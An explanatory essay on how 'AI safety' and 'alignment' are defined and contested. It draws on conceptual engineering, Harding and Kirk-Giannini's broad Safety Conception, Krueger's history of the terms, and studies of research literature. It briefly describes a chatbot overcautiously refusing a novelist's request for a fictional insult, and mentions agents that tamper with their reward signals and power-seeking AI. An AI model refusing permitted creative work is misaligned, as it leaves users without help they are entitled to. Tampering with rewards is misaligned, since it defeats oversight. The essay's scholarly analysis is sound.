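# What "AI safety" and "alignment" should mean: proposals to redefine the terms and disputes over who decides

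## The two words and what it means to redefine them

"AI safety" and "AI alignment" are the usual names for work on keeping artificial intelligence from causing harm, and "safe" and "aligned" describe the systems this work is meant to produce. Neither term has an agreed definition. Some researchers count all work against harm from AI as AI safety, including work on bias and invasions of privacy. Others use the term mostly for work on the risk that a future system kills people on a vast scale or takes control from humanity. A company that calls its chatbot safe may mean that it seldom produces abusive or dangerous text. "Alignment" concerns whether a system pursues the goals people want it to pursue, and writers disagree about which people and which of their wants should count. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that the boundaries of a field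 affect which research gets priority and which experts governments listen to when making policy.

In an invented example of the dispute, a novelist asks a chatbot to write an insult for one of her characters, and the chatbot refuses. The head of moderation at the chatbot's company calls it safer for refusing, because it will now produce less abuse. A researcher who studies how people might lose control of advanced AI thinks the refusal has nothing to do with safety, since the same system might still help somebody build a weapon. The novelist thinks "safe" is a flattering word for overcautious, and that the chatbot has got worse.

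All three could agree on every fact about the chatbot, including exactly which requests it refuses, and still disagree. Further tests would not settle the dispute, because it is about what "safer" should cover. The moderator's usage is not unusual. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe checking whether a language model will produce hate speech as an ordinary part of "safety evaluation", alongside checking whether it will explain how to make dangerous chemicals.

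### Arguing over what a word should mean

Philosophers call this kind of argument conceptual engineering. Cappelen (2020), in *Conceptual Engineering*, defines it as assessing our "representational devices", roughly our words and concepts, and developing improvements to them, as opposed to describing the concepts people already have. Cappelen argues that any word could have meant something slightly different, and that because meanings develop messily and outside anyone's control, it would be surprising if the one we ended up with were the best available. A better one is worth looking for because meanings affect what we can think about and how.

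In one of his illustrations, which closely fits the chatbot case, an all-knowing god announces that "torture", as English speakers actually use the word, does not cover waterboarding. People would keep arguing about whether waterboarding is torture, because they care about what the word should cover. Likewise, a dictionary definition that supported the moderator would not persuade the researcher.

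Cappelen's argument leaves open which meaning is better, and judging that requires a purpose. Haslanger (2005), a philosopher who works on gender and race, explains a method for this in *What Are We Talking About?* In what she calls an ameliorative project, the inquirer asks what the point of having a concept is and which concept would serve that point best. Haslanger defines gender and race by people's positions in a social hierarchy because she wants categories that help to identify and fight injustice. She does not claim that hers are the only acceptable definitions, since different concerns can call for different ones. This applies to AI too. The moderator needs a word that helps staff decide what to block, while the researcher wants one that steers talent towards a neglected danger. Each could design a good definition for the job and still object to the other's.

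In August 2006, for example, the International Astronomical Union (IAU) voted on what "planet" should mean, because it held that its terms should reflect current understanding of planetary systems. Under the definition that passed, a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition, so it became a "dwarf planet", a class the IAU treats as separate from planets, and the solar system was left with eight planets. Members also considered calling these eight "classical planets", which would have left "planet" free for wider use, but that proposal lost heavily, with 91 votes. More than 2,500 astronomers took part in the assembly, but on a separate resolution about Pluto, 237 members voted for, 157 voted against and 17 abstained.

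The vote changed the official meaning of "planet" at once, but the popular meaning changed slowly. Landes and Reuter (2025), in *Conceptual Revision in Action*, estimate that in December 2022 between 60 and 80 per cent of American and British users of Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys, still had a concept of planet that included Pluto. To try to change it, they showed some participants a short explanation of how experts use the word. They later tested the same people from a different account, with filler questions, so that participants would not connect the two surveys. Participants' concept of a planet shifted, but a parallel attempt to persuade people that "dinosaur" includes birds failed, even though palaeontologists now use the word that way. The median gap between the explanation and the test was about five hours, too short to know whether the new meaning of "planet"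 would last.

### What people say they mean and what they do

A group's official definition of a word can differ from the one it uses in practice. Haslanger's example is lateness at her son's school. The district counted any pupil who arrived after the 8:25 bell as "tardy", with penalties up to suspension. But her son knew that his teacher didn't hand in Wednesday's attendance sheet until after first period, so nobody in that classroom was ever tardy on a Wednesday. The district's rule was the manifest concept, the one people take themselves to be applying. The teacher's practice revealed the operative concept, the one that determines how people actually apply the word.

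Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply this distinction to AI safety. They argue that researchers tend to define their field as preventing harm in general, but that in practice many of them treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. They propose that practice should match the broad definition. Their evidence is mainly published definitions, mission statements and introductory texts; they do not report a survey of how researchers sort particular projects, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A company can have the same gap if its published policy defines a safe answer as one that causes no serious harm, while the people who label training examples mark down anything rude. The novelist would then be facing the operative concept, so quoting the policy to her would not help.

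A different pair of terms, concept and conception, deals with differences between groups. A concept is a general idea that many people share, and a conception is one specific interpretation of it. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) gives the example of justice, which has retributive, social and procedural conceptions. The paper discusses how auditors should decide what to measure in an AI system, and shows that the choice of conception has consequences. A system that decides on loans can be called fair when different groups receive loans at the same rate, or when its false positives are equally common in each group, but in nearly all cases no system can satisfy every such measure at once. In simulations the paper cites, equalising the approval rate led lenders to give many poorer applicants loans they could not afford, and the resulting defaults could leave those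 applicants worse off. Equalising false positives avoided that disparity.

The same chapter notes that there are many kinds of safety and that some are hard to measure. Mental safety, for example, is far harder to quantify than the risk of dying from a disease. A team that has to report a figure therefore has a reason to prefer the conception of safety that is easiest to measure, whether or not it matters most.

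The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal theory, advises readers who meet a contested idea such as equality to ask whether people hold different conceptions of it. On this approach, the moderator, the researcher and the novelist share a concept, something like freedom from unacceptable harm, but hold three conceptions of it. Bosworth, however, argues in *What Even is the Concept / Conception Distinction in Political Philosophy?* that every attempt to find what holds the various conceptions together backfires. If he is right, the three may have no shared idea to dispute and may be using the same word for different things. "Concept" and "conception" are still convenient terms for sorting usages, but everyone's use of the word "safe" does not show that the usages have a common core.

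### Four questions that people run together

What a word means now is a question of fact. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, distinguishes two ways to answer it. One is to consult speakers' intuitions about when the word applies. The other is to collect the cases they actually apply it to and look for what those cases have in common. For "AI safety", the first could mean interviewing researchers, and the second could mean examining what safety workshops accept and what safety grants fund. The two methods may well give different answers, for the same reasons as in the school example.

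What the word should mean depends on the purposes it is meant to serve, and present usage cannot settle it. Cappelen recalls a proposal by Andy Clark and David Chalmers that "belief" should include information that a person can reach only with the help of an external device. When others objected that English speakers do not talk like that, they replied that they were not debating standard usage. The researcher can give the same reply to anyone who points out that companies already call moderation "safety", and so can the moderator if the researcher appeals to what the founders of the field had in mind.

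Some writers define a term only for the length of one document. In his 2023 note *AI alignment*, the designer and researcher Andy Matuschak uses "alignment" to mean the technical problem of building a system that does what its operator would intend, and adds that an AI aligned in this sense would still pose terrible risk. A survey of usage couldn't refute his definition, because he makes no claim about how others use the word. Readers can fairly object only if a writer defines a term narrowly and then draws a conclusion that requires a broader sense, for example by showing that a model follows instructions and then announcing that the danger from AI has passed.

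The remaining question is the label, meaning the name of a field or an institute. Two people can agree about which research belongs together and still disagree about what to call it. Chalmers, in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, distinguishes engineering that keeps the old word from engineering that introduces a new one. *A Guided Tour of Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Cappelen and Plunkett 2020) gives four options to someone who finds a concept defective: live with it, abandon it, improve it, or replace it for certain purposes. Arguing that AI safety should include work on bias is an attempt to improve the concept. Coining "existential safety" for work on human extinction replaces the concept for certain purposes and leaves the older phrase in use.

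Keeping the old word is attractive because its reputation comes with it, but the choice needs more justification. For Haslanger, a theorist who takes over an everyday term should meet two conditions. The term should keep its central functions, for instance by still helping to explain the core cases that people used it to pick out. The politics of the change should also be acceptable, which depends on the goals it serves, its intended and unintended effects, and the setting in which people will use the term. Twenty years later, in *How Not to Change the Subject*, Haslanger (2020) concedes that the point of improving a concept rather than replacing it is "somewhat obscure", but suggests that a concept's role in social life can sometimes justify keeping it. "Safety" plausibly has such a role. The word influences laws and budgets, and a campaigner who replaced it with a neologism would lose that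 influence.

### The things people call safe or aligned

Quite a lot of disagreement arises because people apply the word "safe" to different kinds of thing. The table lists five of them, each with a hypothetical case in which a verdict on one does not apply to another.

| What the speaker is talking about | What "safe" claims | How the verdicts can part |
|---|---|---|
| A single output | This text or image does no harm | A model answers one request harmlessly, then gives weapon instructions when the user rephrases it |
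| A trained model | It rarely produces anything harmful across the inputs it will meet, hostile ones included | A model with dangerous knowledge sits behind a filter that stops the bad answers |
| An agent's conduct | The whole course of action does no harm | Opening a file, copying it and sending an email are each innocent; together they leak a secret |
| A deployed product | The model, with its filters, instructions and users, does no harm in its setting | A well-behaved model does damage in a clinic where staff trust it on questions it handles badly |
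| A research field | Nothing about a system: "AI safety" names a subject | A tester coaxes a model into hate speech, which is safety research with an unsafe output |

The distinctions match real differences in technique. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe some methods that change the model itself, such as removing hateful or dangerous material from its training data, and others that act only while it is in use, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. If a filter made the chatbot refuse the novelist, the company has changed the product but not the model. Anyone who obtained the model without the filter could get the insult immediately, so the moderator's "safer" would be true only of the product.

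Some safety evaluations, they add, cover how a model was made, including any environmental damage or harm to the workers who processed its data. By that standard, a company could make a harmless product in an unsafe way.

"Aligned" has a similar range of meanings. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, lists several uses in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. "Alignment" has referred to a technical problem, the community that worried about it, the larger aim of keeping AI from destroying humanity, and any technical work towards that aim. Companies also describe particular models as aligned. "Alignment is going well" could therefore refer to research or to a product, and Krueger complains that it is often unclear whether the speaker has any way of checking. What counts as aligned also depends on the kind of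 system. People expect a translation app to translate when asked, whereas an agent that acts on its own initiative has far more opportunities to do something they would not want.

An AI can also be aligned without being safe. In Krueger's strict sense, alignment concerns what an AI wants, not what it can do. A medical assistant could want only what is best for its patients and still recommend a lethal dose because it does not know the right one. Conversely, a weak system with no access to anything important may be safe whatever its goals.

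### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

The earliest label was "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used it from the early 2000s for an AI that would remain benevolent towards people even when it was far more capable than they were. Later terms named a field or a problem rather than a hoped-for machine.

Krueger gives the fullest account of the later changes in two blog posts, starting with *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. The posts are undated, but he compares a recent conversation with how people spoke five years earlier and then quotes his 2021 doctoral thesis, which suggests he wrote them in 2026. He writes as a long-time member of the community concerned with human extinction, and his descriptions of motives are his own interpretation.

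He says that "AI safety" came into use around 2015, and that people adopted it to make concern about extinction respectable by grouping it with familiar engineering problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that set much of the field's early technical agenda. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote that paper's description of its subject as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from the poor design of real-world systems. The wording is broad, but it doesn't show why the authors chose it. The word "safety" was also in use before 2015, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini list a 2013 paper by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox among works connecting AI safety with safety engineering.

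In their own account of the history, the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". They cite a passage in which MIRI explains its research by the danger of systems whose goals conflict catastrophically with ours. One organisation's description of itself is weak evidence for a claim about a whole field. But the two accounts are reasonably compatible. If Krueger is right, people who worried mainly about catastrophe adopted a word with a wider meaning, so the narrow and broad readings arrived together and neither side in the present dispute can claim the original meaning.

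"Alignment" spread at about the same time. Krueger says that others in the same community used it for the specific problem of stopping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals at odds with those of its creators or of humanity. He recalls that most AI researchers ignored the problem or thought it silly to speak of a machine's goals. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, changed their minds. It had learned only to predict the next piece of text. Given a list of English fruit names with French translations, it would supply "Pomme" after "Apple", but it did not reliably follow plain instructions. Techniques from alignment research turned such models into products that anyone could use. Many researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what people want, rather than getting it to want to do what they want, as the word had meant before.

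Meanwhile, some of the people who had welcomed the breadth of "safety" came to find it a nuisance. According to Krueger, they popularised "existential safety" to resist the dilution of the older phrase, though he does not say who coined it. The astronomers who proposed "classical planet" had likewise added a qualifier to mark off one group of cases, which left the noun itself free to be used more broadly. Krueger notes that Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the British institute, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. Krueger had also come to dislike an earlier pair of labels, "short-term" and "long-term" safety, because they implied that the danger of extinction was far away.

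He claims that the two main words have swapped connotations since his thesis, which described "AI alignment" as the more popular term and the one more specific to existential risk. More recently a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". One remark cannot establish a general shift, but some writing from 2023 shows the earlier connotations. *What is 'AI alignment'?* (Snoswell, 2023) treats bias, misuse and the exploitation of workers as the concrete safety issues, and alignment as a speculative preoccupation of Silicon Valley. The tamer sense of alignment was already in use that year, however. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient, criticizes alignment work for having come down to building a product that people will pay for. So the swap, if it has happened, was probably gradual and went further in some circles than in others.

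The meaning of "AI safety" is also unsettled. Krueger says that people now use it as shorthand for existential safety, but he also points to the index of the International AI Safety Report, which covers a much wider set of concerns. He writes that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry have associated the term with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, autonomous weapons and extinction together, and that this has led some organisations, including government institutes, to call their work "AI security" instead.

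## The proposal that AI safety covers every harm from AI

In a June 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to end this uncertainty by taking the broad meaning of "AI safety" literally. Under their definition, the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

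The definition applies to research projects, so it provides no test of whether a chatbot or any other product is safe. A project qualifies by its aim, so a failed attempt to reduce harm is still AI safety research, while a commercial project that reduces harm by accident is not. Because the definition includes development as well as deployment, it covers harm that occurs before anyone uses a system. It also sets no minimum size for the harm, so the field includes research on insulting stereotypes as well as research on large-scale cyberattacks.

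The resulting field is large. It includes theoretical work that identifies possible harms, from leaks of private data to the loss of human control over advanced AI, and tests of current systems, such as red-teaming, in which testers act as ill-intentioned users. It also includes work on preventing harm, such as "scalable oversight", which seeks ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In one such method, two AI systems debate an answer in front of a person, who may be able to tell which side won even if she could not have judged the answer alone.

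Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare this definition with two narrower ones. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, work is AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. Safety engineers identify hazards in aircraft, power stations and other engineered systems, estimate how likely each hazard is and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. The Engineering Conception is a stronger claim than the one few people would deny, that AI developers could learn from safety engineers.

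### Four test cases

Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the objection that a definition this broad excludes nothing. They reply that it leaves out a good deal of ethical research on AI, because many ethical questions about AI have little to do with reducing harm.

Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, auditing a hiring system for bias is AI safety research if the goal is to stop the system from discriminating. An audit meant only to establish who owes compensation for past decisions would probably not count, because they treat justice for people harmed by AI as a separate goal from preventing harm.

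A theoretical paper might argue that almost any capable agent would have reason to gather resources and power, whatever its final goals. Even if the paper contains no experiment and discusses no existing system, it counts as AI safety work, provided that its author wants to help prevent the harm such an agent could do.

The next case is a bank that uses an AI system to refuse a loan. Researchers in algorithmic recourse work on explanations for rejected applicants, for example that an applicant would have got the loan if her debts had been £2,000 lower. Such an explanation helps her understand the decision and perhaps challenge it, but it does not necessarily help anyone improve the system, and she may be entitled to it even if the refusal was correct. Research that aims only to provide the explanations applicants are owed is therefore outside AI safety, while research that examines the same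 system to correct its mistakes is part of it.

Finally, a political philosopher might ask what could give a government the right to let an algorithm decide who receives welfare benefits. An algorithm could decide every claim accurately and still lack legitimate authority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, so this research also falls outside AI safety. So does more optimistic work, such as research on how AI could enable new forms of political representation.

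| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit that aims to stop a hiring system from discriminating | Counts | Does not count | Counts if it uses the methods of safety engineering |
| Theoretical paper on power-seeking AI | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Explanation owed to a refused loan applicant | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
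| Research on political legitimacy | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

Some of these verdicts depend on what counts as a harm. Anyone who thinks that refusing a person without giving reasons is itself a harm would include the loan explanation in AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's position on power is slightly hard to follow. They say that research on the private concentration of power "clearly belongs" to AI safety, yet they leave out questions about power and legitimacy. These statements are consistent if the included research studies concentrated power as a cause of harm and the excluded research studies who is entitled to hold it. A real project could easily do both, though they do allow one project to belong to several fields.

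Specialists also dispute the meaning of "harm". *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) explains that system safety has for decades meant reducing the risk of physical harm to people, property and the environment to an acceptable level. Governments and researchers now press for a wider notion that includes the ways AI systems reinforce systemic harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge in a footnote that AI safety, as they define it, assumes that certain outcomes are harmful and that researchers can measure them. Work that questions those assumptions will often fall outside the field. The Safety Conception therefore turns part of the disagreement about "safety" into a disagreement about "harm". The moderator and the novelist could both accept it and still disagree about whether a fictional insult harms anyone.

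### Evidence that practice is narrower

Harding and Kirk-Giannini claim that something close to the Safety Conception is already the manifest concept of AI safety, but that the operative concept, the one reflected in practice, is narrower. For the manifest concept, they cite definitions from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the US AI Safety Institute and Wikipedia. All three are broad, but none quite matches the Safety Conception. CSET's definition concerns "unintended behavior" in machine-learning systems, which would leave out cases where a model gives a terrorist exactly the help he wants. The institute's statement mentions only "advanced AI". Wikipedia's definition comes closest, since it includes accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences.

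They cite a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues for the narrower concept. It describes "The AI Safety Problem" as the possibility that advanced AI will threaten human survival or permanently disempower humanity. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss the subject, gives the danger that misaligned AI poses to civilisation as its reason for existing. A 2022 guide by the researcher Sam Bowman uses "AI safety" interchangeably with "AGI safety". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of task. Even the Wikipedia entry later mentions a particular concern with existential risk.

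These examples show that people in the field define AI safety differently. But a narrow mission statement is still an explicit statement, so strictly it is evidence of a second manifest concept, meaning a second concept that people say they are using.

Counts of published papers are slightly better evidence of what researchers do. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, examined whether AI safety research is mostly about existential risk. In November 2023 they searched two large academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus. A paper matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". To find influential work missing from the databases, they also looked for papers related to 11 well-known ones.

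The database search found 2,666 papers, and the second method added 117. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then screened titles and abstracts and read the remaining papers in full. They kept 383 after dropping any that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly intended to make AI safe, or were too specific to one application to be useful elsewhere.

They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, for instance a classifier that makes mistakes when some of its training examples have the wrong labels. The next largest was about poor monitoring of AI systems, including the difficulty of understanding how they reach decisions. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", contained the papers on existential risk and on agents that rewrite their own code or tamper with their own reward signals. Kasirzadeh (2025) later summarised the papers in *From Doomsday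 to Due Diligence*, reporting that only "a very small fraction" dealt explicitly with extinction and that about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete technique for reducing some risk.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a tradition of making technologies such as aircraft and medicines safe, and that the field should be understood more inclusively. They worry that equating AI safety with existential risk drives away researchers who have other motives, misleads the public, and leads people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general. Although they emphasise engineering, they do not adopt the Engineering Conception, because they count purely philosophical papers as AI safety research.

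Their review shows that there is a substantial body of peer-reviewed work on making AI reliable and that little of it discusses extinction. It is much weaker evidence of how people use the phrase "AI safety", partly because the search terms were so broad. A search for "robust" finds papers on mislabelled data even if the people who wrote them have never called themselves safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also point out that they left out most preprints and all the discussion on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where one would expect to find much of the writing about catastrophe. The search terms did not include "bias" or "fairness", so the review cannot be used to test Harding and Kirk-Giannini's main complaint, that researchers treat work on those subjects as marginal. The number of papers on a subject also does not show how much money it receives or whether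 governments listen to its experts.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a larger follow-up, fills some of these gaps. It compared 1,780 papers on AI safety, this time including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, with 1,775 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics. Words connected with catastrophic risk appeared almost only in the safety papers, and words such as "injustice" almost only in the ethics papers. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Overall, the study placed 95.4 per cent of papers in a category it calls "disengagement".

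That last figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The study describes disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a language model put papers in that category simply because they scored low for discussing the other field and for combining its ideas with their own. Most papers on any subject say little about related fields, and someone writing about noisy sensors has no particular reason to discuss injustice. The scoring was also difficult. When the researchers checked 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest at first and became substantial only after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores.

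Patterns of collaboration may be better evidence of how researchers behave. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Yet among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both fields. The separation between collaborators could have more than one explanation. Safety researchers may think that bias is not their subject, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest, or people who trained in different departments may tend to work with colleagues they already know. So there is reasonable evidence that two communities exist, but weaker evidence that a narrow concept of safety keeps them apart.

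### Explaining what the field has in common

Harding and Kirk-Giannini mainly aim to show that the Safety Conception is the best definition, whatever people use now. They judge it by how well it serves two purposes: (A) explaining what makes the most typical research programmes in AI safety part of one field, and (B) helping to reduce the harms that AI systems cause.

Their argument from purpose (A) begins with the variety of the field. It is not obvious why a philosophical paper on power-seeking belongs to the same field as software that detects unusual inputs. The Safety Conception's explanation is that both aim to reduce harm from AI.

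They argue that the narrower definitions leave out work that everyone recognises as AI safety. Most technical research in the field consists of experiments on existing models, including work on resistance to attack, training with human feedback, and interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. None of these is deeply connected with catastrophe in particular, so the Catastrophic Conception would arbitrarily exclude much of this work. The Engineering Conception would exclude the paper on power-seeking, because engineering methods are poorly suited to its question.

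They generalise from these two failures, arguing that any narrower definition would hide connections between research programmes. A language model, for example, produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Any wider definition would admit projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and it is difficult to see what would then unite the field. They conclude that the Safety Conception has the ideal level of generality.

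The claim about hidden connections has some independent support. In comparing the two fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both use autoencoders, neural networks that learn compact representations of data. Ethics researchers use them to study bias in a model's representations, and safety researchers use them to find the concepts a model has learned.

But Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument against the Catastrophic Conception has a weakness that they only partly address. Under the Safety Conception, a project's aim determines whether it counts as AI safety. If the same test applies to the Catastrophic Conception, an experiment on today's models counts when the researcher hopes it will help avert a future catastrophe, so much of the work they say is excluded would be included. They reply that such a researcher must also assume that lessons from present systems will carry over to future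 ones. Two papers could then report similar experiments, and only the one whose authors made this connection would count, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call gatekeeping.

Their own definition can also classify identical experiments differently. Training a model on human feedback can make it less harmful, or just more pleasant to use. If two teams ran the same experiment, one to reduce harm and the other to win customers, only the first would be doing AI safety research. Any definition that depends on aims will sometimes do this, so it can't be a defect of the Catastrophic Conception alone.

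The generalisation is also too quick, because connections between subjects give researchers a good reason to read each other's work but do not rule out a narrower field. Cardiology is a useful specialty even though heart disease and diabetes share causes. A wider field might also have a unifying aim, such as making sure that AI benefits society, which would cover both harm reduction and research on legitimacy. That aim may be too vague to be useful, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini would need to show this, and they say only that such unity is hard to see. Purpose (A) therefore gives a good reason to reject the Engineering Conception but a weaker one to reject the Catastrophic Conception.

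### Three imagined research communities

Purpose (B) concerns the practical effects of a definition, which it has indirectly by influencing research priorities and the choice of experts. To compare the definitions, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities and argue roughly as follows.

1. The Safe community ranks projects solely by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and policymakers consult its experts according to how much they know about preventing harm.
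2. The Catastrophic community applies the same standard, but only to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering community considers every harm, but only projects that use engineering methods.
3. Each restriction automatically gives a low priority to some projects that would prevent harm, and excludes some people who know how to prevent it.
4. The two restricted communities are therefore likely to prevent less harm than the Safe community.
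5. Any other way of choosing projects and experts would also depart from merit, so it would also be likely to do worse.

They give further reasons for the third step. People who understand how AI affects society may have useful ideas about every kind of risk, including catastrophic risk. Technical work is easier to do and assess on systems that already exist. Traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of the harms that an autonomous AI agent might cause. They also suspect that either narrow definition would make it easier for companies to talk about safety while neglecting much of it.

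The argument relies mostly on its first step. If a community always picks the best projects, giving it more to choose from cannot make its choices worse. But a definition of AI safety does not rank projects. A funder who adopts the Safety Conception still has to choose between a bias audit and a paper on power-seeking, and might choose by fashion, by personal contacts or by which project will be published sooner. Ranking is itself a large task. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* drew on judgements from more than 270 experts. A fair comparison would be between a broad community and a narrow one that both have ordinary human habits, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not make it.

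An author can adopt the broad definition and still keep to familiar topics. A review of the field by D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, opens by defining AI safety as a field that works to mitigate the harms AI systems cause. The research directions it highlights are giving AI systems ethical principles, scalable oversight, interpretability and corrigibility (roughly, designing a system so that it lets people correct it). Someone who held the Catastrophic Conception could have chosen much the same list, though the review concentrates on areas where philosophers can contribute most, which explains some of the selection.

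Even so, the broad Safety Conception has an advantage that doesn't depend on perfect judgement. It lets a bias researcher make her case for a safety grant, whereas the Catastrophic Conception makes her ineligible however good her project is.

Another weakness is that purpose (B) already favours a definition in terms of harm. Someone who cared most about legitimate government or justice for past victims would choose a different purpose, and could reach a different definition by the same method. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can fairly answer that hardly anyone would want a concept of safety that did nothing to reduce harm. But accepting the purpose does not commit anyone to the Safety Conception. A fire brigade probably prevents more deaths by fighting fires than it would if its job were to prevent death in general. Accepting the purpose does not settle whether a field works better with a broad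 remit or a narrow one, which is an empirical question.

### Division of labour

A narrow AI safety community might do no damage if other people were working on the harms it ignored, just as the fire brigade works well partly because hospitals exist. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare their three communities as though each were the only one, but AI ethics has its own conferences and experts, so bias is still studied when safety researchers leave it alone. The comparison should consider how much harm all the fields prevent together.

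Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe some benefits of keeping the communities apart, although overall they favour more collaboration on shared problems. Each community can pursue its own lines of inquiry without a forced synthesis that weakens both. Researchers can also avoid divisive arguments about values and concentrate on concrete results. However, both fields may neglect important problems, and researchers in each may waste time rediscovering what those in the other already know.

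One of their examples is especially relevant to chatbot moderation. Weidinger and colleagues had earlier reported that methods for making language models less toxic can also bias their predictions against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would record an improvement and miss the new bias, and a team that measured only bias might not know what had caused it. Some technical goals conflict more directly. Researchers have proved that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Cases like these are the best argument for closer contact between the fields, but the fields can share results without both being called AI safety.

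The name matters more outside research. Suppose a minister sets up an advisory panel on AI safety and invites only people who call themselves safety researchers. If "safety" refers only to catastrophe, nobody on the panel may know much about discrimination or privacy. A division of labour among researchers would not help unless the minister knew to consult ethics researchers too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is most persuasive in cases like this, although a government could also solve the problem by naming its panel more carefully.

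### Whether catastrophic risk would lose priority

Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that a field covering every harm would neglect the worst ones. In the Safe community, they argue, work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it turned out to be the best way to reduce harm. If it did not, giving it priority would have been a mistake, and the Catastrophic community would be the less safe one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it is not the best way.

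The reply is logically sound, but it again assumes that the community judges merit correctly, and there is reason to doubt this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that technical work is easier to assess on existing systems. A funder who has to justify each grant can check within months whether an audit reduced discrimination, but may never find out whether a theoretical paper made a future catastrophe less likely. A community that tried to rank every project on the same scale could therefore come to favour work on harms it can measure, even if other harms were more important. People who want a protected field for catastrophic risk can accept that priorities should follow merit and still expect open competition to undervalue their work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not discuss this version of the worry.

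Kasirzadeh responds to two objections. The first is that fixes for present systems will not work on a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. She answers that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that early aircraft inspections developed over decades into today's strict standards. This history is encouraging about institutions and habits, but that kind of progress relies on learning from failures, and someone who fears extinction will reply that the first serious failure might leave nobody to learn from it. The second objection is that talk of extinction usefully concentrates attention and money. Kasirzadeh agrees that focus has value, but thinks it becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. She adds that visible short-term benefits can help to justify spending on long-term risks. If she is right, short-term and long-term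 safety work support each other, and a broad field would threaten catastrophic-risk research less than advocates of that research fear.

### Merging venues, teams and funding

Harding and Kirk-Giannini end by recommending that research on social harms, such as bias and invasions of privacy, appear at the same conferences and in the same journals as research on catastrophic harms. Where existing venues can't accommodate both, they recommend creating new ones. They also say that researchers who study toxic output should follow interpretability research, and that those who study deception by AI should learn from work on misinformation. Companies, in their view, should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Funders should be open to projects that are not presented as reducing existential risk, and political discussions of AI safety should include experts on both kinds of harm. Harding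 and Kirk-Giannini expect many readers to find this obviously sensible, and note that others, including Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, have made similar proposals.

Some of the recommendations are better supported than others. Reading across fields takes little effort, and the conflict between reducing toxicity and reducing bias is a good reason to do it. Opening grants to a wider range of applicants also follows fairly directly from the argument about merit. Merging company teams carries more risk. A combined team could notice conflicts between safeguards earlier, but a manager under pressure could also move all of its staff to whichever problem was attracting bad publicity. With separate teams, it is at least visible when one loses staff. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no evidence from companies that have tried either arrangement.

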